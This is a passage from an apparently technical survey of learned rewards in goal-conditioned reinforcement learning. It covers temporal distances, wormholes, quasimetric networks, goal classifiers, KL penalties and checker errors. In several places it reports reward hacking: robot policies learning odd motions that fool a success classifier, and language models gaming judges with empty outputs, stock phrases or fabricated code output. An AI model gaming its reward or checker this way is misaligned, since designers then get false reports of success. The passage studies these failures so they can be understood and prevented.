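The baseline agent also observed only its gripper's position, while the agents that succeeded had camera images and a different reward. Seeing the cloth through a camera would probably not have helped on its own, because the straight path would still have been the quickest way to reduce the gripper's distance to the goal.

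### Pixels and embeddings

When the goal is a photograph, a program can measure the distance to it by adding up the pixel-by-pixel differences from the current camera image. Florensa and colleagues plotted this distance while a simulated ball, seen from above, rolled around a wall to its target. The distance stayed at the same noisy level until the ball arrived after four seconds. It then dropped, but never reached zero because the two images never matched exactly.

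The flat stretch occurs because, with a small ball on a plain floor, the current image differs from the goal image only in the pixels where the ball is and where it should be. Once these two patches stop overlapping, the total difference is the same at ten centimeters as at a meter. The agent therefore gets almost no guidance until the ball is nearly at its target, much as with a sparse reward, and the reward is also noisy.

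Another option is to compare embeddings of the two images. Distances between embeddings are less sensitive to single pixels, but an embedding trained to reproduce images still reflects what they look like. Florensa and colleagues point out that in earlier work of this type, nothing ensures that states separated by few actions have embeddings that are close together.

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) compared an embedding distance with a temporal distance in the same agent, LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever). LEXA learns a *world model*, a network that predicts in compressed form what its camera will show after each action. One policy explores by looking for situations where the predictions of several copies of the predictor differ. A second policy, the achiever, practices inside the world model, using images from past experience as goals.

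The achiever's reward came in two versions. The cosine version measures the angle between the model's internal states for the current image and for the goal, and pays most when they point the same way. The temporal version uses a network that estimates the number of steps between two images. After training without any task reward, the agent received goal images from 40 test tasks in four simulated environments. Its success rates were:

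| Environment | Cosine | Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with objects to move | 6.0% | 37.5% |
| Two blocks and two bins | 45.8% | 69.4% |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 56.1% | 31.4% |
| Poses of a walking robot | 73.1% | 36.7% |

Mendonca and colleagues explain the first two rows by what the goal image contains. The image shows both the arm's pose and the objects' positions, and the cosine reward depends on how well both match. The agent controls the arm directly, so its pose is easy to match, and the resulting policies put the arm in the right place but ignore the objects. Under a temporal distance, the arm's pose matters little because the arm can reach it in a few steps, and most of the distance comes from the objects. In the bins, the gap between the two versions was mainly in tasks with both blocks, which fits this explanation.

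The last two rows show the opposite result. These environments contain only the robot's body, so when an image looks like the goal image, the robot has usually reached the goal. The temporal network had to learn from scratch what the embedding provided from the start. A designer who knows that the goal is only the agent's own pose may do better with the cruder embedding distance.

### Learning distance from recorded steps

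A recording shows how many steps lie between any two of its states, so a network can learn temporal distance without labels from people. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, used this for both simulated robots and a real one. Their program takes a state at time $i$ and a later state at time $j$ from one episode, and trains a network to predict $j - i$:

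$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,(d_\psi(s_i,s_j) - (j-i))^2\,\big].$$

The policy then trains with $-d_\psi(s,g)$ as its reward and collects new episodes, and the cycle repeats. Because the network learns how long the current policy takes to reach the goal, its estimates fall as the policy improves. In eight hours, a real robotic hand with nine joints learned from camera images to turn a valve by 180 degrees.

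The method averages only over episodes that contain both states, so it again counts luck as skill. Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate this with two routes like the ones above. One takes two steps if it works and otherwise ends in a trap, and the other always takes three. Episodes that end in the trap never reach the goal, so the average leaves them out. The learned distance of the risky route is therefore 2 even if it fails 99 times out of 100, and an agent that always moves to reduce the distance will take that route.

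Hartikainen and colleagues address this by minimizing the sum of distances over the whole episode, not just the distance at the next step. An agent caught in the trap then receives a penalty at every later step for being far from the goal. This works if the network assigns the trap a large distance, but no recording leads from the trap to the goal, so the training data contain no distance for that pair. The researchers acknowledge that a learned distance is meaningful only for states like those it was trained on, and they recommend choosing goals from recent experience. Adding up distances worked better even in their simulated environments, which had no randomness, and they write that they don't fully understand why.

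Limited episode length creates a second bias toward short distances. An episode of 100 steps cannot contain two states 150 steps apart, so the longest trips are missing from the data. The method's distances may also violate the triangle inequality.

### Wormholes

A rare error in a distance estimate can do much more harm when a planner uses the estimates. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) built a map from an agent's stored observations in *Search on the Replay Buffer*. Each observation is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the value function predicts that the agent can get there within a set number of steps. The arrow's length is the predicted number of steps. To reach a distant goal, the program finds the shortest path through the map, and the policy takes the agent from each point on the path to the next.

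A set of 1,000 stored observations has 999,000 ordered pairs, most of which never occurred together in training. If the network wrongly places one pair in 10,000 close together, the map has about 100 false shortcuts, which Eysenbach and colleagues call "wormholes". Like a planner that picks infeasible targets, a shortest-path search tends to use these errors, because a false shortcut between distant places makes a path look shorter than any real route.

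Standard Q-learning was especially bad at estimating these distances. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, an unreachable goal has a value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output. The network therefore predicted a probability for each number of steps, like the evaluator that Zhao and colleagues later built, with a last category for everything beyond a limit. Without this change, the method did worse than acting at random.

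They also trained several value networks from different random starting weights and combined their predictions, using either the largest distance or the average. The predictions tend to be similar where the networks have data and to differ elsewhere, so when one network wrongly predicts that two states are close, another will often predict that they are far apart. In simulated houses, where the agent navigated from panoramic images, this *ensemble* raised success by 10 to 20% on goals at least ten steps away. The complete method reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time. Ensembles cannot remove errors that all the networks share. For example, every network may treat two bedrooms that look alike as the same room.

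LEXA adds distant pairs to its training data. When it draws two images from different imagined episodes, it labels them with the largest distance the network can output. Dynamical distance learning lacks such examples, and without them LEXA learned more slowly and did worse on the hardest block tasks.

But the labels are guesses, and some err in the opposite direction, overstating the distance. Two episodes can pass through nearly the same spot, so states from different episodes can be close together and still be labeled with the maximum distance. Suppose two states are 3 steps apart, the maximum is 15, and half of the training examples for this pair come from different episodes. A network trained on squared error would predict the average of the two labels, 9. The maximum also applies to both distant and impossible goals, so the reward is flat for both.

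*PALMER* (Beker, Mohammadi and Zamir, 2022) is stricter. It draws an arrow on the map from point A to point B only if it finds a short recorded sequence in which the agent began near A and ended near B. A predicted distance alone can therefore no longer create a shortcut.

Whether two states count as near still depends on a learned embedding. PALMER trains it to place two states close together only if the trip is short in both directions. This is cautious, but the hall and kitchen would not count as neighbors, so the planner would miss a door the agent could use. If the embedding confuses the two bedrooms, the planner can treat a recording that starts in one as if it started in the other, which brings back the wormhole, a false shortcut between distant places. Even a good plan joins recordings whose ends don't quite meet. Beker and colleagues have the agent try out its plans and store the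 ones that work, which replaces the approximate joins with real trips, but the map still leaves out trips the agent has never made.

### Networks that obey the triangle inequality

A network can also have a structure that makes violations of the triangle inequality impossible. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compute the distance as a symmetric part plus a one-way part:

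$$d(x,y) = \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert + \max_i \max\big(0,\; h_i(x)-h_i(y)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ and $h$ are learned embeddings. For the one-way door, the values of $\phi$ in the hall and the kitchen can be 1 apart, and a single $h$ can be 0 in the hall and 8 in the kitchen. The distance from hall to kitchen is then 1, because the second term is zero, and the distance from kitchen to hall is 1 + 8 = 9. Liu and colleagues proved that this form can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a bounded, closed space as closely as desired.

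A network built to obey the triangle inequality does so even with random weights, as *NFTR* (2026) points out, so obeying it does not make the distances correct. The inequality only makes the distances consistent with one another, which means it spreads errors as readily as true information. If the network wrongly puts the attic one step from the hall, creating a wormhole, everything near the hall also becomes close to the attic.

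Quasimetric RL, the method of Wang, Torralba and colleagues, adds a training objective that pushes against false shortcuts. If every step costs 1, it solves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d_\theta(s,g)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad d_\theta(s,s') \le 1 \text{ for every recorded step } s \to s'.$$

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The links cannot stretch, so the objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, and the distance between them equals its length. In the house, each recorded step is a link, and training pushes the kitchen and the hall apart until the chain of nine steps through the garden is taut. If each action always has the same effect in a given state, and there is enough data and a flexible enough network, the learned distance is exactly the smallest number of steps.

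If no recorded route connects two states, only the network's generalization limits the distance it learns between them. The network should then tend to overestimate that distance, which can make the agent miss some real routes but keeps it from following routes that don't exist. This protection fails if the network gives two different places the same embedding, because the distance between them is then zero.

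Randomness is a bigger problem. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent to one of ten exits at random, the goal is one exit, and the other nine are dead ends. A single recorded success forces the distance to the goal to be at most 1. Myers and colleagues replace this limit, in a method called temporal metric distillation (TMD), with a condition that averages over outcomes:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big].$$

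For the teleporter, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This converts to about 23 steps, so the agent would prefer any certain route shorter than that. TMD starts from distances learned by contrastive learning and combines this condition with a network that obeys the triangle inequality. Myers and colleagues tested it with six seeds on the OGBench datasets:

| Task | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL | TMD | Ordinary value learning |
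|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze, short recorded trips | 18.4% | 10.8% | 37.3% | 18.5% |
| Four-legged robot, maze with teleporters | 2.3% | 19.5% | 49.6% | 32.0% |
| Point, maze with teleporters, short recorded trips | 8.6% | 4.1% | 29.3% | 44.4% |

The second row fits the prediction that quasimetric RL underestimates the length of routes that depend on lucky jumps. In the third row, a value function with no special structure did better than TMD, so enforcing the geometry does not always give better results than a simpler method.

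When a network learns each distance from the one a step later, small errors accumulate over thousands of steps. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, also train on longer jumps. If the agent reached a waypoint $k$ steps later in a recording, the target for the first state is $k$ steps plus the predicted distance from the waypoint to the goal. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps. A physical robot arm trained with it could carry out several tasks in a row, although the recordings showed those tasks only separately. However, the learned distances are biased toward the recorded agent's behavior, because an inefficient route in the recording makes the waypoint look farther away than it is.

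Quasimetric RL limits how distance changes only along motions in the data, so the network has to extrapolate to all others. A later variant replaced the recorded steps with a rule that distance grows at the same rate in every direction, which suits a rolling ball but not a vehicle that cannot move sideways. ReQRL, a method by Yamada and colleagues, estimates from the data which displacements the agent can achieve within a short time. It then requires the distance to the goal to fall by exactly that time along the best of these displacements. A second rule discourages distances that fall toward a wall, but it still assumes that the agent can move equally well in every direction. On OGBench, ReQRL mostly beat both earlier methods.

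### If the distance were correct

A perfect temporal distance would prevent at least some exploitation. If the distance counts the true number of steps on the best route, it is zero only at the goal, and an agent can reduce it only by making real progress. Standing at the wall no longer gives a high reward, because the goal is still eleven steps away. The distance has no wormholes, or false shortcuts between states, and matching the arm's pose increases the reward only by the few steps it saves.

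Using a correct temporal distance as the reward would still not get the cloth over the box. In open space, the number of steps the gripper needs is roughly proportional to its straight-line distance from the target, so the distance in Singh and colleagues' baseline was already close to a correct temporal distance. But it measured how far the gripper was from a target position, while the designer wanted the cloth draped over the box.

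A more accurate distance can even make this kind of failure more consistent. Liu and colleagues show that, when many states satisfy a goal and actions have fixed effects, the best value for the goal is the value of the best state that satisfies it. Measured in steps, the distance to a goal is therefore the distance to the nearest state that satisfies it. Suppose the goal is a set of coordinates for the mug, and the arm needs 30 steps to deliver it upright but 12 to knock it over so that it rolls into place. The correct distance is 12, and an agent that minimizes it will knock the mug over.

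Specifying the whole state would rule out the overturned mug but add requirements nobody cares about. A distance counted in steps also measures effort rather than importance. If a goal image shows a kettle on the other side of the kitchen and a burner switched off, moving the kettle may take thirty steps and switching off the burner one. An exact distance still favors switching off the burner, but a learned distance that is wrong by a single step may not.

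Someone also has to choose the goal state. For the valve, Hartikainen and colleagues had a person look at the final images of recent episodes and pick the one closest to the desired result, and ten such choices were enough. A photograph fully shows a valve's angle, but it would not show whether the valve was screwed down tightly enough to stop a leak, and a better measure of distance to the photograph would not add that requirement.

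## Learned goal classifiers and why policies find their errors

A distance-based reward uses a single goal state, and every visible detail of that state becomes part of the goal. A goal classifier learns from many examples of success and failure, which makes it easier to show which details matter. But the classifier also has to classify states unlike any of its examples, and a policy in training tends to find the ones it misclassifies.

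### From labeled examples to a reward

The designer collects states $s_n$ and gives each a label $y_n$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A network then learns to output $p(\text{success} \mid s)$, written $p(s)$ below, by minimizing the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_n \big[\,y_n \log p(s_n) + (1-y_n)\log(1-p(s_n))\,\big].$$

A success that the network scores at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this sum, and one scored at 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most. If one classifier has to cover many goals, the network takes the goal as a second input, and $p(\text{success} \mid s, g)$ replaces the predicate $f_g$.

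During reinforcement learning, the program runs the classifier on each new state and turns its output into a reward. Singh and colleagues use $\log p(\text{success} \mid s)$, which is 0 for a classifier score of 1, −0.7 for 0.5 and −3 for 0.05. Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, the total reward is the logarithm of the probability that every state in the episode is a success, according to the classifier, if the steps are treated as independent. Log-probabilities also tend to rise gradually as the agent approaches the goal, so they give it more guidance than a sparse reward does.

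This gradual rise is not guaranteed. A neural network's output can jump after a tiny change in the image, and then the reward is about as hard to learn from as a sparse one. Singh and colleagues smoothed their classifier with mixup, which trains it on blends of two examples. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7.

Other designers want a sparse reward. In *PAKT* (2026), Johannsmeier and Narang trained a robot arm on assembly tasks with a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Every accepted state then earns the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by raising a score from 0.9 to 0.99.

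### What a classifier can express

A goal image specifies one state, while a classifier can specify any set of states, so the arm in the bookshelf task could use whichever free slot was nearer. Averaging two goal images would not allow this choice, because the result would show a half-transparent book in each slot, which matches no real state.

If the success images include different lighting and arm positions, the classifier can also learn to ignore both. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), an account of the same research at Berkeley, suggests everyday goals that people could specify with pictures, such as a glass with a certain amount of wine, folded clothes or a set table.

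### The argument for exploitation

Singh describes a robot arm trained to push a green object onto a red marker, with a classifier's success probability as its reward. By the end of training, the classifier gave a probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The arm had learned an odd movement that the classifier misclassified as success because its examples of failure included no such movement.

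The general argument behind this case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A classifier is reliable only for states that resemble its training examples.
2. Training moves the policy toward states with high scores.
3. Some high-scoring states unlike the examples are false positives.
4. Therefore, false positives make up a growing share of what the policy does.

**Reliability near the examples.** This limit follows from how the classifier learns. A network that fits its training data perfectly outputs

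$$p(\text{success} \mid s) = \frac{n_+\,d_+(s)}{n_+\,d_+(s) + n_-\,d_-(s)},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of successes and failures in the data, and $d_+(s)$ and $d_-(s)$ are the densities of each near state $s$. Where the data contain neither, the formula gives 0/0, and nothing in the training objective favors one output over another. The network still outputs a number, based on whatever features separated its examples. If the gripper happened to be to the left of the mug in every success image, a gripper on the left may be enough for a high score.

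*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models, that strong optimization pushes them toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. But false positives don't have to be unfamiliar. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of programs and models that check language models' answers. One checking program accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. It has false positives even though it was never trained on examples and so has no unfamiliar states. The argument therefore needs only a weaker first premise, that false positives exist somewhere the policy can reach.

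Reinforcement learning moves a policy toward behavior that scores highly, but the policy can learn only from what it has tried, so whether it finds a classifier's errors depends partly on chance. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, Li, Wu and Liu trained a language model on mathematics problems, using another model as a judge to accept or reject each answer. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model began submitting empty outputs, which made up 88% of the false positives. It settled into this habit within about 170 training steps. The other five runs used the same kind of judge and did not collapse, so a weakness in the judge does not guarantee that a policy will exploit it.

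High-scoring false positives are easy to find for some language-model judges. Gupta and Joshi cite tests with replies that contained no answer, only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are older models, and the spread among them shows that the problem depends heavily on the judge. For robots, the arm with the odd movement shows that such false positives can exist, but not how common they are.

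Singh and colleagues also trained physical robots with a classifier that was fixed after its initial training. The policies failed every trial on all three tasks (pushing the mug, draping the cloth and shelving the book). Exploitation of the classifier could explain these failures, but it may not explain all of them. When the researchers trained simulated robots to open a door, nearly every run failed with a fixed classifier, as did nearly every run with a sparse reward that was always correct. Some policies may therefore have failed because they got too little guidance. Singh and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of failure examples has to cover every part of the space the robot can visit. The alternatives are to keep adding the policy's own states as failures or to ask a person about selected images during training.

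### When the conclusion fails

Even if all three premises hold, false positives become more common only if the policy can produce them and they yield more reward than what the policy would do otherwise. The classifier might mistake an image of a mug floating above the coaster for a success, but no arm can let go of a mug and leave it in the air.

Real success may also be easier to reach than false success. Suppose the classifier accepts both equally and, as in the mug example, each step before acceptance gives a reward of −1. A policy that has learned to reach both will then achieve real success only if that takes fewer steps.

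Recent work on physical robots appears to include examples of the favorable case. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier for each task on data collected beforehand and used its yes-or-no output as the only reward. Their system, HIL-SERL, learned tasks that included assembling a motherboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. It reached nearly perfect success rates on almost all the tasks after one to two and a half hours of training.

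Johannsmeier and Narang built on this system and tested it on four assembly tasks, including inserting a memory module into a computer. They did five training runs for the memory module and one for each of the other tasks. Success rates over 100 attempts were between 98% and 100%.

Both systems make real success easy to find. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times, and half of each training batch comes from a store of these demonstrations and later corrections. The person also watches the training and can take over when the robot acts unsafely or unhelpfully, which would interrupt at least the more obvious forms of exploitation. In Johannsmeier and Narang's tasks, the robot already holds the part at the start of each attempt, so it can reach fewer unusual states. The experiments show that a learned reward can work well in practice, but not which of these conditions kept the policy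 from exploiting the classifier.

### How a KL penalty reweights outcomes

Designers often limit how far training can move a policy. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the difference between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a complete outcome, such as a whole episode or answer, and $\pi(x)$ is its probability. The divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically, and large if the trained policy often does things that the starting policy rarely did. Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

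$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0).$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss the exact solution:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Each outcome's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also sets out, is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives

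$$r(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Putting this into $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose that 5% of the starting policy's outcomes are successes, which the classifier scores at 0.95. Another 2% are false positives with a score of 0.99, and the remaining 93% are failures with a score of 0.05. The reward is the score itself. At $\beta = 0.2$, the multipliers are $e^{4.75} \approx 116$ for successes, $e^{4.95} \approx 141$ for false positives and $e^{0.25} \approx 1.3$ for failures. Multiplying by the starting percentages gives about 578, 282 and 119, which correspond to 59%, 29% and 12% of the total. The same calculation for other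 values of $\beta$ gives:

| Penalty weight β | Successes | False positives | Failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5% | 2% | 93% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 11% | 5% | 84% | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 29% | 12% | 0.85 |
| 0.135 | 64% | 34% | 2% | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 53% | 47% | 0% | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0.99 |

As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, but true success rises to 64% and then falls. At first, successes and false positives both replace ordinary failures. Once hardly any ordinary failures are left, false positives can increase only by replacing successes.

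As $\beta$ falls, an outcome becomes more common as long as its reward is above the policy's current average. Successes score 0.95, so their share peaks when the average score reaches 0.95 and then falls. The average score keeps rising, so a designer who watched only the score would see improvement throughout.

Small changes to the scores alter this result. If successes scored 0.99 and false positives 0.95, true success would keep rising and reach 95% at $\beta = 0.02$, but false positives would grow from 2% to 22% at $\beta = 0.2$ before shrinking. A classifier that ranks every success above every failure can therefore still make false positives more common. If the designer replaced the scores with a yes-or-no output, successes and false positives would have the same multiplier. Their ratio would stay at five to two, and true success would level off at 71% without falling.

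With $\log p$ as the reward, the multiplier is $p^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is $p$, equivalent to drawing outcomes from the starting policy and keeping each with probability equal to its score. This gives 42% successes, 17% false positives and 41% failures. At $\beta = 0.02$, successes make up 24%, almost the same as in the table.

Because the formula multiplies starting probabilities, a false positive can also be too rare to matter. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso used a search program to find text that a reward model scored highly. A standard chat model would produce the highest-scoring text with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. Its reward was only two or three points above average, so the text would become common only if the penalty weight were around 0.002 or lower.

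The formula describes an ideal policy that can choose freely among complete outcomes. A robot has less control, because a mug may slip whatever the arm does. The formula also assigns zero probability to any outcome the starting policy never produces, while real training can create new behavior.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested the prediction on simulated robot arms. Training could change only which of 24 fixed random inputs a frozen robot policy received, so the formula was exact or nearly exact. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes (1 means the orders match perfectly) was 0.89 for false positives involving the wrong object and 0.79 for success. In some runs, success fell as training concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs, which is the decline shown at the bottom of the table.

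### Low error on the data is not enough

In the example, a classifier that accepts every outcome scoring above 0.5 correctly classifies 98% of the starting policy's outcomes, but only 25% of the outcomes from the policy trained with $\beta = 0.02$. The classifier is the same, but the trained policy mostly produces outcomes that the classifier gets wrong.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Luo and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization. *Regret* is the difference between the true reward of the best possible policy and that of the trained one.

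A simple case shows when low classifier error is enough to guarantee a good policy. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, the classifier accepts or rejects each one outright, and it is wrong about a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. If every outcome the policy can reach makes up more than $\varepsilon$ of the data, the classifier must be right about all of them, because misjudging even one would push the error above $\varepsilon$. A policy that maximizes acceptance then has no regret. But if some failure makes up $\varepsilon$ or less of the data, the classifier may accept it, and a policy that always produced this failure would get a perfect score without ever succeeding.

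With camera images, this condition is almost impossible to meet. Each image in Singh and colleagues' robot experiments consists of 21,168 numbers, so hardly any image occurs twice and nearly every outcome is rarer than any achievable error rate. Limiting how much the policy changes gives a weaker guarantee. If training makes no outcome more than $C$ times as common as in the data, the error rate can grow at most $C$-fold. In the example, false positives are 37 times as common at $\beta = 0.02$ as at the start, and the error rate has also grown 37-fold, from 2% to 75%.

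A KL penalty limits such changes only on average, and with some rewards it barely limits the average reward a policy can reach. Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V is the true utility and $X$ is the error. The reward has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Formally, $e^{tx}\Pr(U > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $t > 0$. They prove that if the starting policy's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target $M$ and any limit $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has an average reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$.

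Suppose the starting policy gets a reward above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, so it gets rewards above 1,000 once in a million attempts. A policy that gets them once in a thousand attempts raises the average reward by about 2, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only about 0.006. A policy that instead produces rewards above a million more often can get the same increase with a divergence of about 0.00001. Both policies behave like the starting policy almost all the time, so if the extreme rewards come from errors and true utility has no heavy tail, true utility hardly improves.

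Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if $V$ and $X$ are independent, neither has a heavy tail, $V$ has no upper limit and $U$ has a continuous distribution.

Neither result applies to a goal classifier. Its probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so no outcome can have an enormous reward, and Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards for this reason. The hopeful result doesn't apply either, because true success is either 0 or 1 and so has an upper limit, and because the classifier's error depends on true success. A classifier can only score a success too low and a failure too high. In the example, the reward is bounded, but the true success rate still drops from 64% to 4%.

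### Random errors and systematic errors

The damage from an error also depends on whether the policy can learn to cause it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if, among equally correct answers, it occurs independently of the question and the wording. A *systematic* error depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

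Suppose a checker randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of correct ones. A wrong answer then receives an average reward of 0.2 and a correct one 0.5. The difference of 0.3 is smaller than the 1.0 that a perfect checker would give, but it still favors correct answers. In general, the difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the rate of false positives and $\rho^-$ the rate of false negatives. In theory, the policy learns more slowly when $J$ is small, stops improving when $J$ is zero and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

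Language models can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Its accuracy on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. When they reversed half of the rewards, which makes $J$ zero, learning stopped. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4, so the formula doesn't predict every case.

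Egashira and colleagues added different kinds of errors to an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained two small language models with it. Random errors delayed learning but changed the final accuracy little. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect, even when the checker rejected every answer in English and one of the models learned to answer in Chinese instead.

Systematic false positives did more damage. A checker that accepted any answer close enough to the correct one was passing nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. This left the policy little to learn from, and its accuracy leveled off.

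In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The model's final accuracy was 85.6% with an error-free checker, 64.3% when the word was a polite opening, and 0.6% when it was the name of a programming language. The polite opening left the arithmetic intact, but the language name led the model to write something like computer code and then make up the code's output.

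To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues looked at answers the policy gave before training and compared the accuracy of those containing a given phrase with that of other answers to the same questions. Rewarding a common phrase that appeared mostly in wrong answers caused collapse. Rewarding one that appeared mostly in correct answers made accuracy level off below its usual maximum. A rare phrase that appeared mostly in wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could learn to use it.

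The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers the checker accepted, so that it accepted errors only above the correct answer or only below it. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was worse, apparently because the reward pushed the model's answers consistently in one direction.

Different types of checker tend to make different errors. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Training does not always increase the share of false positives. In a study by Zhang, incomplete tests for computer programs let some wrong programs pass, but the share of these false positives did not increase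 over 800 training steps, and accuracy on separate tests was unaffected.

The errors of a robot's goal classifier are systematic, because a fixed network gives the same image the same score every time. The policy can exploit these errors if the robot controls the conditions that cause them. For example, if the classifier makes mistakes when the gripper hides the coaster, the arm can cause the error on every attempt. Mistakes caused by evening light act much like random errors, because the arm has no control over the light.

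Most of the direct evidence on random and systematic errors comes from a narrow selection of language models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

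## Training the classifier against the policy's own states

When a policy exploits a classifier, the designer can add the misclassified states to the examples of failure and retrain the classifier. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced VICE, a method that keeps retraining the classifier while the policy learns and treats every state the current policy visits as a failure. States used this way are called *adversarial negatives*.

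### How VICE works

A person first collects examples of success, such as images of the mug on the coaster. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to output 1 for the success examples and 0 for the policy's states.
3. Compute a reward for each state from the classifier.
4. Update the policy to collect more of this reward.

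Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a mug beside the coaster a score of 0.99, and the policy learns to put the mug there. In the next round, those states enter the classifier's training data with the label 0. Each one adds $-\log(1-0.99) = 4.6$ to the loss, whereas a failure that scores 0.05 adds only 0.05, so training mainly corrects the mistake. No success example shows a mug beside the coaster, so the output that minimizes the loss for that state is now 0.

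As the policy in VICE drifts toward false positives, it collects the examples that correct the classifier, so the designer doesn't have to guess in advance which failures will look like successes.

### The discriminator and its reward

The classifier in VICE has an unusual form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, which the program can look up. The function $p(s,a)$ is learned and represents the probability of success up to a constant factor. The letter $D$ stands for *discriminator*, the usual name for a classifier that separates real examples from another network's output.

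The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Since $1 - D = \pi/(p+\pi)$, dividing $D$ by $1-D$ cancels the denominator and leaves $p/\pi$. Therefore

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1-D(s,a)) = \log p(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The first term rewards success, and the second gives a bonus for actions that the policy rarely takes. The average of the second term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its behavior is. Suppose $p$ is 0.8 for the push that puts the mug on the coaster. While the policy makes this push only 1% of the time, $D$ is 0.99 and the reward is $\log 80 \approx 4.4$. Once the policy makes it 80% of the time, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's push from a success example, so $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0, even though the estimate of success, $p$, is still 0.8.

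The derivation uses only $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the policy takes an action once it is in a state. A full comparison would also include how often the policy visits each state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this omission biases the negative examples.

### Wanting an event once or at every step

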